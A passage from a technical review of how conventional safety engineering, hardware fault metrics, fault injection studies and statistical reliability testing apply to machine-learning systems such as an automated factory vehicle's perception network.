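Rueß and Burton go further than Khlaaf or Dobbe. They argue that traditional safety engineering depends on a responsible human who can take over, deterministic behaviour that makes tests meaningful, well-defined operating conditions, and a complete and correct specification before the system enters service. AI systems, in their view, violate all four conditions. For example, an automated emergency brake has to act faster than any driver could. People also use AI mainly in situations that nobody can fully specify in advance.

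The argument about human fallback is weaker than it seems, because engineers assure airbags by conventional means even though airbags also fire too quickly for anyone to intervene. The arguments about conditions and specifications are stronger, because situations that no engineer specified can always arise on a street.

Rueß and Burton accept that a team can sometimes make established safety methods applicable to an AI system. The team can restrict what the AI does, collect so many driving scenarios that few surprises remain, or add a conventional safe channel with a monitor that switches to it when the AI proposes something dangerous. It can also replace the AI with ordinary control software. Rueß and Burton consider this approach suitable only for a rather small class of systems, because it gives up much of the autonomy and self-learning that make AI attractive. They don't say how small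 the class is, but it would probably include a factory vehicle that moves at walking pace and has a simple obstacle sensor to stop it.

For everything else, they propose to manage uncertainty. Engineers would identify every relevant source of uncertainty, from noisy sensors to unrepresentative training data, estimate how much each contributes, and trace its effect through the system from perception to action. More information can reduce the uncertainty that comes from ignorance, but not the uncertainty that comes from chance. The safety case would then argue that the total uncertainty is tolerable.

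They sketch a calculation for a perception unit. "Faulty" means that the unit violates its safety specification, and "Failure" means that the whole system acts unsafely. By Bayes' rule,

P(Failure | Faulty) × P(Faulty) = P(Faulty | Failure) × P(Failure).

If perception is the only possible cause of failure, P(Faulty | Failure) equals 1, and the probability of failure is the product on the left. If the unit violates its specification in one encounter in 1,000, and one such violation in 100 leads to unsafe behaviour, the system fails in one encounter in 100,000.

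This arithmetic would be familiar to a fault tree analyst, but the way engineers obtain P(Faulty) is new. Rueß and Burton describe the option of training several networks from different starting points and using the spread of their answers as a measure of ignorance. However, if none of the training pictures showed crouching workers, the networks may all agree and still be wrong.

Rueß and Burton call parts of their proposal sketchy and speculative, and they point out that existing ways of calculating confidence in a safety case can give implausible results. They would keep proven techniques for the deterministic parts of a system.

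Reinforcement learning makes the problem harder. A reinforcement learning system acts, receives a reward or a cost, and adjusts its behaviour accordingly, sometimes while in service. In *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, Bragg and Habli (2018) argue that traditional methods have "limited use" here because they focus mainly on hardware and because engineers typically apply them only before deployment. The first reason is a little overstated, since SHARD, one of the three traditional analyses they list, is a method for software. The second describes a habit that could change, since a team could repeat its analysis after every change to the system, although it could not keep up with one that changed by the hour.

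The paper recommends shifting from preventing known failures towards ensuring that a system can adapt safely to conditions nobody predicted. Yet it presents its argument as a safety case in a standard notation, with four supporting claims: the system is in a safe configuration, it can change its configuration safely, it can move safely to a fail-safe state if it can't do that, and the fail-safe state is itself safe. The paper leaves the evidence for these claims to future work.

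Bragg and Habli also note that a system may never learn which action is safest if engineers forbid every risky one, but may hurt someone while it learns if they forbid too little. Training in simulation avoids the injuries, but the simulation will differ from the real world. Bragg and Habli suggest that the system could update its own safety case as it learns, an idea they call highly contentious. Much of this doesn't apply to the factory vehicle, because its network stopped learning before entering service.

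### Where the camps part

Habli has co-written papers on both sides, one with Bragg and, a year later, the 2019 York paper that supports reuse. Burton has also published with McDermid and Habli. These positions are compatible because they mostly concern different levels, although four disagreements remain. Khlaaf, Dobbe and the York group all build on established practice to analyse the whole system and the harm it could do. They all want something more for analysing the learned component and why it failed to detect a worker, and the York group wrote AMLAS for that purpose.

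The critics of reuse disagree about whether model errors can be assigned rates. Khlaaf denies that anyone can quantify the new failures as engineers have done for control equipment, and Dobbe follows Leveson in holding that complex systems are not regular and random enough for a purely statistical treatment. Rueß and Burton, however, want to quantify almost everything. This puts them closer to Pereira and Thomas, who expect every learned model to have some error rate that developers can estimate.

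People also disagree about whether the older methods can find the new hazards. The York group thinks an adapted HAZOP can. Dobbe prefers STPA, and Khlaaf considers it a necessary addition for analysing emergent behaviour. All of them argue largely from principle and chosen examples, which can't show how many hazards a team would find with one method and miss with another.

A third disagreement is about how much rules for the development process can show about a learned model. Khlaaf objects that a model's design determines how it learns, not what it learns, so she wants the rules to also cover where the data comes from. Rueß and Burton doubt that any fixed list of activities is enough and would prefer evidence about the finished system. The York group still relies on a process, AMLAS.

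Finally, Khlaaf agrees with the York group that a safety argument needs a fixed use. She compares AI with aviation, where authorities certify a particular aircraft design and have no procedure for vehicles in general, and she argues for a separate risk assessment for each application of a general-purpose model. If a model is released with no stated limits on its use, she considers its risk intractable to assess because there are too many possible applications to examine. Rueß and Burton accept that a system's surroundings will keep changing in ways nobody specified, and they would have the safety case change too, even during operation.

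## Random hardware faults in computers that run neural networks

Supporters and critics of reuse come closest to agreement on the computer that runs a neural network. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) leaves hardware and software faults in that computer to IEC 61508 and to ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, and concentrates on errors of the trained model. Some faults that appear in a neural network are also caused by the computer. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) describes a neuron that randomly changes its connection while the network is in service. Such a neuron consists of numbers in memory and the code that processes them, so the cause is an ordinary fault in the computer. Many of the lost connections in the catalogue proposed by Silva Neto and colleagues would have the same kind of cause.

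Even with this agreement, engineers may not be able to carry out the old analysis on computers that run neural networks, because a neural network makes some steps of the analysis much harder.

### The established calculation

Engineers start with a raw failure rate for each part of the hardware. The rate of bit flips in a chip's storage cells depends on the voltage, the temperature and the stored value. *Enabling Cross-Layer Reliability and Functional Safety Assessment Through ML-Based Compact Models* (2021) therefore recommends that suppliers provide a model that calculates the rate from these conditions, although they could also provide a single worst-case figure.

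The engineers then set aside the safe faults, which cannot violate a safety requirement, such as a bit flip in a memory cell that no program reads. For the dangerous faults, they estimate the diagnostic coverage, the share that a safety mechanism detects or controls in time. They then add up the dangerous faults that remain uncovered and compare the total with the targets in the standard.

ISO 26262 has two targets for the design of the hardware and one for the overall rate of dangerous failures. The first is the single-point fault metric (SPFM). In the terms that *ACCESS* (2024) uses, it is

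SPFM = 1 − (λ_SPF + λ_RF) / λ,

where λ_SPF is the rate of dangerous faults in parts with no protection, λ_RF is the rate of dangerous faults that get past the protection, and λ is the rate of all faults. The latent fault metric (LFM) is a similar percentage for faults that nobody notices until a second fault makes them dangerous, such as a dead alarm circuit. The probabilistic metric for random hardware failures (PMHF) is the rate, in FIT, at which random faults violate a safety requirement. Texas Instruments (2020) lists the targets.

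| Level | SPFM | LFM | PMHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASIL B | at least 90% | at least 60% | at most 100 FIT |
| ASIL C | at least 97% | at least 80% | at most 100 FIT |
| ASIL D | at least 99% | at least 90% | at most 10 FIT |

According to In Compliance's *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics*, the standard requires the PMHF target for ASIL C and D but only recommends it for ASIL B, and it permits an alternative method based on failure rate classes.

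A chip can have a low rate of dangerous failures and still miss the SPFM target. Texas Instruments (2021) estimates a raw rate of 19.31 FIT for one of its automotive chips, with 8.13 FIT from permanent faults in the silicon, 1.20 from transient faults in the silicon, and 9.98 from the package. After the company allows for safe faults and diagnostics, 3.67 FIT remains, well within the strictest budget. But the chip's SPFM is only 80.75 percent, below the target even for ASIL B. Its rate of dangerous failures is low mainly because it has few failures of any kind, and the rest of the system would have to make up for its weak diagnostics.

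The budget covers everything that could violate the same safety requirement, so engineers have to divide it. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes a ready-made control unit rated at 3 FIT, which would leave 7 of the 10 FIT for the other hardware in an ASIL D function. Engineers often use a fault tree to combine the shares. Automated driving still uses this practice. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) includes a quantitative fault tree, or a similar calculation called Markov analysis, for random hardware failures.

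The most common protections are decades old. Error-correcting memory stores a few extra check bits with each word of data. If one bit flips, the pattern of mismatched check bits identifies it, so the memory can restore it. The usual design corrects one flip in a word and detects two. Engineers can also run the same program on two processors in lockstep and stop the vehicle if their outputs differ. With a third processor, the vehicle can keep running on the majority output.

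Two processors that run the same network will produce the same wrong output when the network is wrong, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error. The metrics don't count such errors either. BSI's *Road vehicles functional safety product development at the hardware level* notes that ISO 26262 does not address the nominal performance of a system, so a computer could meet every target in the table while correctly running a network that misses crouching workers.

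### An illustrative calculation

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that the computer in the factory vehicle has raw upsets, meaning bit flips of all kinds, at a rate of 1,000 FIT. Of these, 2 percent alter a safety-relevant output, and the protections catch 99 percent of those that do. The remaining rate is

1,000 × 0.02 × (1 − 0.99) = 0.2 FIT,

which is one fiftieth of the ASIL D budget. The answer is very sensitive to the two percentages.

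| Upsets that alter a safety-relevant output | Share of those caught | Remaining rate (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 99% | 0.2 FIT |
| 2% | 85% | 3 FIT |
| 10% | 99% | 1 FIT |
| 10% | 85% | 15 FIT |

The same example shows a weakness of the SPFM for neural networks. Without protection, 20 of the 1,000 FIT are dangerous, and the SPFM is 98 percent. If the designers double the size of the memory and every extra bit is harmless, the raw rate rises to 2,000 FIT and the SPFM to 99 percent. The design now meets the ASIL D target for this metric, but the vehicle is no safer because the dangerous rate is still 20 FIT. A neural network can have many bits that hardly matter, so its engineers should pay more attention to the remaining rate of dangerous faults than to the percentage.

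The 1,000 FIT could come from a supplier's data. The 2 percent and the 99 percent are harder to obtain.

### Which bit flips change the output

Engineers can often work out the effect of a cracked solder joint from a circuit diagram. To find the effect of a flipped bit in a neural network, they use fault injection, in which they flip the bit on purpose, run the network and compare the result with a normal run. A wrong result without any error signal is called silent data corruption.

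TensorFI was an early tool for this purpose. It works with TensorFlow, a software library that represents a neural network as a graph of mathematical operations. TensorFI copies the graph, leaving the original unchanged, and any operation in the copy can return a corrupted value. In *TensorFI*, Chen, Narayanan and colleagues (2020) ran 1,000 random injections on each of ten inputs for every model and type of fault. With one bit flip per run, a recurrent network that reads handwritten digits gave a wrong answer less than 1 percent of the time. In another digit-reading network, nearly every flip in the final operations, which pick the answer, caused an error.

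The effect of a bit flip also depended on the kind of output. A classifier picks the label with the highest score, so a flip does no harm if the same label still scores highest. A model that steered a car was more sensitive because its output was an angle, and any large disturbance could turn the wheel.

Random fault injections give a good estimate of the average but don't find all the dangerous bits. Testing every bit would find them but takes too long. Chen, Li and colleagues (2019) calculated in *BinFI* that testing every bit in the output of one operation in the image classifier VGG16, for one picture, would take more than 276,525 hours, or about 31 years.

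BinFI, which is built on an earlier version of TensorFI, saves time by assuming that errors propagate monotonically, meaning that a larger error in a number never has a smaller effect on the output. If flipping one bit is harmless, then flipping any less significant bit in the same number should also be harmless. BinFI can therefore use binary search. It flips the middle bit, moves to a more significant bit if the flip is harmless or a less significant one if the output goes wrong, and repeats until it finds the boundary between harmless and harmful flips. It searches the bits that are 0 separately from those that are 1, because flipping a 0 raises a positive number and flipping a 1 lowers it. For a 32-bit number, this takes about six trials instead of 31.

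Real networks are only roughly monotonic. Chen and colleagues give the example of a disturbance *x* that reaches the output by two routes, with a combined effect of 2 × max(*x* − 1, 0) − max(*x*, 0). When *x* is 2, the two terms cancel and the output doesn't change. When *x* is 0.5, the output changes by −0.5. BinFI would wrongly skip the smaller disturbance because the larger one was harmless.

In tests on four models for driving tasks, this rarely mattered. BinFI found an average of 99.56 percent of the critical bits with about a fifth of the trials that a complete search needs, while the same number of random injections found about 19 percent. In one steering model, it still missed roughly 10,000 critical bits over ten test pictures. BinFI did worse on a network with an older, non-monotonic normalisation step, where it found nearly all the critical bits but almost a quarter of the bits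 it flagged were harmless. False alarms are safer than missed bits because they lead engineers to protect too much rather than too little. Today's language models use different activation and normalisation functions from most of the networks in these tests, so BinFI's accuracy on them would need to be tested separately.

More recent work mostly uses random sampling with explicit error margins. Bhaduri, Taheri and colleagues (2026), in *SENTRY*, studied vision transformers, a newer type of image classifier. The smaller of their two networks has 5.5 million parameters, which take up 177 million bits, and flipping each one in turn would take about 56 years. For a large population, the number of trials needed is close to

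*n* = *t*²*p*(1 − *p*) / *e*²,

where *p* is the expected failure rate, *e* is the margin of error and *t* is a constant that depends on the confidence level. With the most cautious guess for *p*, which is 0.5, a margin of 1 percentage point and 99 percent confidence (*t* = 2.576), *n* comes to about 16,600, whether the network has five million parameters or five billion.

In 16,538 trials on the smaller network, 2.93 percent of the flips caused a failure (99 percent confidence interval 2.60 to 3.27 percent). Of these 485 failures, 450 were catastrophic, meaning that accuracy collapsed or the calculation broke down. The larger network, with 21.7 million parameters, had a failure rate of 3.18 percent.

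Nearly all the failures came from flips in the top exponent bit of a parameter. The networks stored each parameter as a 32-bit floating-point number, which has a sign bit, eight exponent bits that set the scale and 23 mantissa bits that hold the digits. If a parameter is 0.5, flipping its lowest mantissa bit changes it by less than one part in a million, flipping its highest mantissa bit makes it 0.75, and flipping its top exponent bit makes it about 1.7 × 10³⁸. In the smaller network, 87 percent of flips in the top exponent bit caused a failure. In the larger network, 4,600 flips in mantissa bits caused no failures.

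This explains the overall figure of 3 percent, because one bit in 32 is 3.1 percent of the memory, and 87 percent of that is 2.7 percent. The result depends mostly on the number format and only slightly on what the network has learned. That is encouraging for reuse, because engineers may be able to predict much of the effect from the format alone. But some parts of the network were more vulnerable than others. In the final normalisation layer, which has only 384 parameters, 11 percent of flips caused a failure.

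Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, found a similar pattern in language models. They flipped single bits in three models with about 4 to 8.5 billion parameters while the models worked on 13 sets of problems. On yes-or-no reading questions, Microsoft's Phi model normally scored 84 percent. Flipping the top exponent bit of a 16-bit number lowered its score to 63 percent, but flipping a bit in any other position left it above 80 percent. When the bit positions were random, the three models lost an average of at most about five percentage points on any set of problems.

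The timing and location of the flip also mattered. Language models write one token, or piece of a word, at a time. On multiple-choice questions, errors during the first token did more damage than later ones because that token is usually the answer. Errors in the early layers tended to fade in later layers, but errors in the last three or four had few layers left in which to fade. Huang and colleagues also compared number formats and found that small integers withstood flips best, followed by 16-bit and 32-bit floating point. The most fragile was bfloat16, a 16-bit format that gives more of its bits to the exponent than standard 16-bit floating point does.

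Bit flips can also cause failures in networks with integer parameters. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes 500 trials on OPT-125M, a small language model with 8-bit integer parameters. In each trial, about three bits in every 10,000 flipped at random. Most trials did little harm, but in 26 of them the model's ability to predict text collapsed, and in some of these cases a single flip was enough to reproduce the collapse. The flip rate was far higher than expected from radiation at ground level, so the 26 trials are weak evidence of how often this would happen in service. But they show that a network with many spare parameters can still have a single point of failure.

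The main measurements are hard to compare directly.

| Study | Where the flips were | Result |
|---|---|---|
| BinFI, steering models | Results of operations, 32-bit fixed point | 27 to 53% of bits critical, depending on the model and the steering error allowed |
| BinFI, image classifiers | The same | 9 to 18% of bits critical |
| Bhaduri and colleagues | Stored parameters, 32-bit floating point | About 3% of flips caused a failure |
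| Huang and colleagues | Parameters and intermediate results, mostly 16-bit floating point | Average loss of up to about 5 percentage points in accuracy |

An engineer who used the 3 percent figure to analyze a steering model with fixed-point numbers could be wrong by a factor of more than ten, so the effects step needs new data for each combination of network, number format and task.

It also needs a different definition of failure. These experiments mostly count wrong answers or lost accuracy, and Chen and colleagues state in the TensorFI paper that they do not separate safety-critical errors from the rest. For the factory vehicle, a flip that makes the network confuse a pallet with a crate is probably safe. But Bhaduri and colleagues do not count a small loss of accuracy as a failure, and 234 of their trials ended with one. If that loss meant that the vehicle no longer detected crouching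 workers, it would be one of the most dangerous outcomes on the list.

Errors also differ in how long they last. A bit flip during a calculation may spoil the result for one picture, but a vehicle that takes ten pictures a second processes a new one a tenth of a second later. A flipped parameter affects every picture until someone reloads the network. The vehicle's computer could limit how long such an error lasts by regularly checking the parameters against a protected copy, and the safety analysis would then need to show that the checks are frequent enough.

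### How many faults the protections catch

Diagnostic coverage often determines whether a chip meets its ASIL, according to *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026). Error-correcting memory, an established technique, works well for stored parameters because it restores a flipped bit before the network reads it, regardless of what the bit represents. *ReaLM* (2025) assumes this protection and studies only errors in the arithmetic.

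Even memory is not fully protected. Huang and colleagues point out that some graphics processors, and some of the memory inside them, lack full error correction. Error correction can also fail when two bits flip in the same word, though good memory will usually detect the error. When Huang and colleagues flipped two bits in the same parameter, the Phi model's average score was 61.9 percent, compared with 64.0 percent when they flipped one.

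Arithmetic faults are a larger problem than memory faults, because error-correcting memory cannot detect that a result was already wrong when it was stored. Lockstep processors would catch most of these errors, but they double the computing hardware, and the processors that run neural networks are already large and use a lot of power. Chen and colleagues warn in the BinFI paper that traditional duplication can also delay a vehicle's reactions, which is dangerous.

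Researchers have therefore looked for checks that need less computation. Most of the work in a neural network is matrix multiplication, which can be tested with a checksum. If a layer multiplies a matrix of inputs *A* by a matrix of parameters *W* to give *Y*, the program adds the rows of *A* together, multiplies the resulting row by *W*, and compares the result with the sum of the rows of *Y*. Without errors, the two should match apart from rounding. Huang and colleagues applied this check only to the most vulnerable multiplications, about 31 percent of the total work, and recovered 80 to 90 percent of the accuracy lost to the faults. They also had the models generate the first token twice and compare the two versions, which detected 82 percent of the harmful faults and increased the time to the first token by only 3.4 percent.

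These are good results for so little extra work, but they are well below the 99 percent in the illustrative calculation. At 85 percent coverage, the example leaves 3 FIT, and whether that fits the budget depends on how much of it the other hardware uses. The checksum percentages are also not quite diagnostic coverage, because Huang and colleagues measured recovered accuracy, while diagnostic coverage in ISO 26262 is based on dangerous faults.

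Results from real defects are less encouraging. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, tried checksums on computers with genuine faults and found that the checksums did not detect errors reliably. They concluded that repeating the calculation may be the best solution. Their experiment covered only training and used few faulty computers, but it is stronger evidence about real hardware than simulated bit flips are. A team that claims 99 percent coverage because a checksum caught 99 percent of injected faults should expect a regulator to ask how closely those faults resemble real ones.

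Another option is to protect only the bits that matter most. Bhaduri and colleagues suggest error correction for the exponent bits and limits on how large intermediate values can become. *FKeras* (Weng, Meza and colleagues, 2024) proposes storing only the most sensitive parameters in triplicate. Selective protection saves space and power, but the safety argument then depends on the earlier fault injection experiment, because the hardware won't protect any critical bit that the experiment missed.

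### Defective processors and faults during training

Most of these experiments assume a single random bit flip in an otherwise working processor. But some processors have a lasting defect that corrupts results only at certain temperatures or under heavy load. *ReaLM* treats permanent faults as relatively easy to detect, which is reasonable for a circuit that always gives the wrong answer but less so for a processor that passes its tests and fails occasionally in service.

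Ma and colleagues worked with 15 defective computers that a cloud company had kept out of service or withdrawn from it. They paired each one with a healthy computer and trained identical language models on both, using settings that make healthy machines produce identical results, so any difference had to come from the defect. In the most detailed test, three of the defective computers produced no errors, while on the worst one nearly 3 percent of the values in one type of calculation were wrong. Errors also tended to come in bursts. An analysis that assumes one isolated bit flip per run would not represent a machine with such frequent or clustered errors.

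Training was surprisingly tolerant of the errors. At each step, a training program calculates a gradient, which determines how it adjusts the model's parameters, and the errors changed the gradient by at most 5.1 percent. Most of the defective computers produced models about as good as those from healthy computers. But when Ma and colleagues trained one model on a defective computer, it scored zero on a set of reading questions, compared with 91 percent when trained on a healthy computer. A burst of errors had occurred near the end of training, leaving too little time for the model to recover. The same defective computer produced normal models for other tasks.

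Hardware faults with smaller immediate effects can do more lasting damage. In *TrainSDC* (2026), faults in one part of a language model's attention mechanism, which determines how strongly each word influences the others, caused lasting damage, while faults in some other parts had larger effects that soon faded. Engineers who watch only for sudden jumps in the training error would miss some of the faults that cause lasting damage. In experiments by Ma and colleagues, the training error could look completely normal while a defective computer was corrupting the calculations.

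Ma and colleagues report that Meta attributed six interruptions to silent data corruption during 54 days of training its Llama 3 model, and that Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini. Meta used about 16,000 processors. If all of them ran for the whole 54 days, six events correspond to roughly 290 FIT per processor. This rough figure comes from a data centre and includes only errors that Meta noticed and that interrupted training. It can't be used directly in the analysis of a vehicle, but it suggests that the calculation should include defective processors as a separate item alongside radiation.

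A random hardware fault during training can also become a systematic fault. Suppose a defective processor in a data centre damages the factory vehicle's network just before training ends, and the manufacturer then copies the damaged parameters to every vehicle. The whole fleet now has the same fault, and no vehicle's FIT budget includes it. A final test would easily catch a network that scores zero. It would probably miss a slight drift in the parameters, but Ma and colleagues found that such drift changed a model's answers no more than shuffling the training examples did. Manufacturers can reasonably treat it as another source of ordinary model error.

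### What carries over and what is missing

For the hardware inside the vehicle, engineers can keep the raw failure rates, the FIT budget, the fault tree that combines the shares, error-correcting memory and lockstep processors, because these barely depend on what the program calculates. The raw rates are a small exception. Parameters in a trained network are usually smaller than 2 in magnitude, so their top exponent bit in floating point is usually 0. If a cell that holds 0 flips more or less often than one that holds 1, the average rate in the supplier's data will be slightly wrong for this bit, which matters most.

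Teams need new measurements of the effects of faults and the coverage of protections, and a change to the network can make those measurements out of date. A team that converts its network from 32-bit floating point to 8-bit integers can reuse the chip's failure rates, but it has to repeat the fault injection.

The size of the hardware may be a harder obstacle than the neural network. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* warned in 2018 that automated vehicles need computers several orders of magnitude more powerful than traditional control units, which makes many detailed analyses burdensome or even impossible. The 2026 study of RISC-V chips still describes exhaustive fault injection as impractical, and proposes using machine learning to choose which faults to inject. That could save a lot of work, but engineers would need evidence that the model doesn't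 miss dangerous faults.

Many injection tools also change only the software's numbers and don't simulate the circuits. BinFI ignores faults in the processor's control logic because that logic takes up little of the chip. But a fault there can make the processor hang or read the wrong data, which flipping a single parameter would not reproduce. *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025) notes that the way faults spread through this kind of hardware is often poorly understood, and simulates the circuit itself to study it. *Safe-NEureka* (2026) describes a neural network processor for satellites with triplicated control logic. Its evaluation simulated 100,000 faults for each scenario and counted "hang" as a separate outcome, but had to use small network layers because the simulations were so slow.

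Another gap concerns ageing transistors, which delay signals and make some calculations give wrong results, especially at low voltage or high temperature. *The Quest for Reliable AI Accelerators* (2026) reports that engineers lack accurate models linking this wear to the timing errors it causes and to the network's accuracy. Without such models, a single constant failure rate may be too optimistic for an old vehicle in hot weather.

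Programmable hardware is the least settled case. In a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a configuration memory determines how the parts of the chip connect, and engineers can build a neural network directly into the circuit. A flipped configuration bit can cut a connection or turn an adder into a different circuit, and the damage lasts until the chip reloads its configuration. A lost connection between neurons can then be a literal hardware failure, unlike in the 2017 example. Engineers already know how to triplicate such circuits, reload their configuration regularly, and test them by deliberately flipping configuration bits. But the share of flips that affect a safety-relevant output depends on the circuit's layout as well as on the network, so results from an ordinary processor won't transfer. A manufacturer that moved the factory vehicle's network to an FPGA would need new raw rates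 for the configuration memory and new injection experiments, even if every network parameter stayed the same.

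## Failure rates, redundancy and monitors for a model's own errors

The network in the factory vehicle can fail to mark a crouching worker as a person even if every bit in the vehicle's computer stays intact. To handle such errors with fault trees and redundancy, engineers need to know how often they happen. Khlaaf doubts that anyone can supply that number. Aviation practice offers little help, because the recommended method for aircraft fault trees leaves out errors in ordinary software (Pai, 2025, *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*).

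### A rate for systematic errors

A fixed network's errors are systematic, but they occur unpredictably because nobody controls which images it receives. People step in front of the vehicle at unpredictable times and in unpredictable postures. Butler and Finelli described the same effect in ordinary software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). A program is either right or wrong on each input, but its errors occur at random when the system feeds it random inputs.

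Pai turns this into a definition. The probability that a network fails is

P(failure) = Σ *e*(*x*) P(*x*),

where the sum covers every possible input *x*, P(*x*) is the probability of that input in service, and *e*(*x*) is 1 if the network gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The errors *e*(*x*) depend on the version of the network, and the probabilities P(*x*) depend on where people use it. A change to either can change the failure rate.

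Suppose the vehicle's network never misses a standing person but misses one crouching person in 1,000, and one encounter in 100 is with someone crouching. It then misses one person per 100,000 encounters. If the factory moves its labels to the bottom of the pallets, and people then crouch in one encounter in ten, the rate rises to one in 10,000 even though the network is unchanged. Retraining can also change the rate. It adjusts parameters throughout the network, so the new version may miss people the old one detected, and engineers have to measure the rate again.

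At 20 encounters an hour, one miss per 100,000 encounters is 2 × 10⁻⁴ misses an hour, or 200,000 FIT. That is a million times the 0.2 FIT that remained for bit flips in the illustrative hardware calculation. Many misses will do no harm because the person is out of the vehicle's way, but even if only one in 100 leads to a hazard, the rate is 2,000 FIT, still 10,000 times the hardware figure. In this example, better protection against bit flips would make almost no difference to the total risk.

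The network's failure probability of 10⁻⁵ per encounter falls in the SIL 4 band for functions that act on demand, but its hourly failure rate is 20 times the limit for SIL 1. The hourly rate is the right measure here because the network works continuously. A supplier could make the network look far safer than it is by quoting the per-encounter figure instead.

Pai puts a rate of this kind into a fault tree for an example aircraft warning system, which uses a camera to detect "No Entry" signs while the aircraft taxis. Under the safety assessment, the probability that the system misses a sign must be at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation. Pai enters the network's misses as a basic event, at the same level as random hardware failures, and calls this a departure from conventional practice.

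The system takes 12 pictures as it approaches a sign and confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least six. If the network misses the sign in 10 percent of pictures and the misses are independent, the probability of seven or more misses is about 5 × 10⁻⁵. This is well within the target, so a network with that miss rate appears to be good enough.

But 12 pictures taken seconds apart show the same sign in the same light. If glare makes the network miss either all 12 or none, the system misses 10 percent of signs, about 2,000 times the calculated figure. Pai acknowledges that the pictures are not independent and uses the calculation only to set requirements. Engineers must then test the finished system on realistic sequences. This division of work is sensible, but it leaves the hard part, measuring how often misses occur together, to the test. Pai estimates that about 26,000 independent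 pictures are enough to check the per-picture error rate to within 1.2 percentage points, but those pictures would show little about whether misses cluster.

Fault trees can also include other kinds of perception error. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) builds one for hazardous braking in an automated car, whose basic events include missed objects and underestimates of the car's own speed. An analyst can therefore enter a model error into a fault tree as a number, provided they record the model version and operating conditions it describes. Khlaaf's objection then becomes a practical one about whether anyone can measure that number well enough.

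### How much testing a rate needs

Suppose a network misses each person with probability *p*. The chance that it gets through *n* independent encounters without a miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the true miss rate is below *p*, testers must bring that chance down to 5 percent, which takes about 3/*p* encounters without a miss. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) tabulates the results and gives 4.6/*p* for 99 percent confidence. If the network misses one person during the test, the requirement for 95 percent confidence rises to about 4.7/*p* encounters.

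The same rule works for hours of operation. The table applies it to a factory group with 1,000 vehicles that each run 5,000 hours a year.

| Rate to demonstrate | Failure-free hours needed (95% confidence) | Time for 1,000 vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 FIT (the missed-person example) | 15,000 | About a day |
| 1,000 FIT (upper limit for SIL 2) | 3 million | About 7 months |
| 10 FIT (upper limit for SIL 4) | 300 million | 60 years |
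| 0.2 FIT (the hardware example) | 15 billion | 3,000 years |

The modest target in the first row could be demonstrated in a single day of testing. But one day covers only that day's lighting, staff and stock, so the testers would still have to spread the hours over all the conditions in which the vehicles will work. The targets in the last two rows cannot be demonstrated before the vehicles enter service.

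Butler and Finelli did similar calculations for aircraft software. For a system that just meets a target of one failure per billion ten-hour flights, testers running 10,000 copies at once would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure. Finding and fixing bugs does not solve the problem. In one earlier experiment, a program's failure probability fell from 0.98 to less than 0.001 per input as programmers removed the first six bugs. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend and estimated that reaching the target would require removing 23 bugs, the last of which would take about 340,000 years to appear.

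The limits are less severe for software that rarely acts. If a program receives one input a month in service and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the test would take only 16 days by Butler and Finelli's formula. An emergency shutdown system might be used almost this rarely, but a network that processes ten pictures a second is not.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached much the same conclusion by a different route. They consider an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for a time *t*₀ without failing. For this observer, the probability that it will run for a further time *t* is

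*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has a 50 percent chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and a 10 percent chance of lasting another 9,000. To claim much more than that, the observer needs to have had good reasons to expect high reliability before the test began.

Littlewood and Strigini looked for such reasons and found mostly weak ones. For example, if a development method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, an observer with no other knowledge should give the next one an 11 in 12 chance of success. That is far below the confidence needed for a 10⁻⁹ requirement. The requirement is reasonable, because even at 10⁻⁹ failures an hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

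Later work tries to make better use of engineers' prior knowledge. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) combine this knowledge with road tests through conservative Bayesian inference, which uses the least favourable assumptions consistent with what the assessor knows. They expect a substantial advantage if the vehicle's design gives strong grounds for confidence before testing, but a network with millions of unexplained parameters gives few such grounds. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) concludes that machine learning rules out most established ways of gaining assurance and so makes operational testing even more important.

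Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, where they objected to readers who credited them with a fixed limit such as 10⁻⁴, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence. They also noted that cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests possible, so the main doubts were now whether the test equipment and the method of judging each answer could be trusted. Both doubts apply to the factory vehicle. A simulated worker may be easier to detect than a real one. With real pictures, people usually have to judge the answers, and if they overlook one person in 10,000, their labels cannot support a claim of one miss in 100,000.

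### Proven in use, and the record of driverless fleets

Companies often hope to avoid such tests by counting hours of past service. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a typical client who has logs of about 10⁸ failure-free hours for an operating system and wants to use it at SIL 3. Under the 3/*p* rule, 3 × 10⁷ hours would be enough, but the rule applies only if future inputs have the same distribution as past ones and if somebody noticed every failure.

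Ladkin and Littlewood insist that "the same" means identical. They give the example of software with a hidden maintenance mode, in which it stops performing its critical function. If the old users never entered the input that triggers this mode, but the new users occasionally do, the software's perfect record does not predict how it will behave for the new users. In another case, software soon stopped working properly when assessors jammed the GPS signal, although its developers were sure that it did not depend on GPS.

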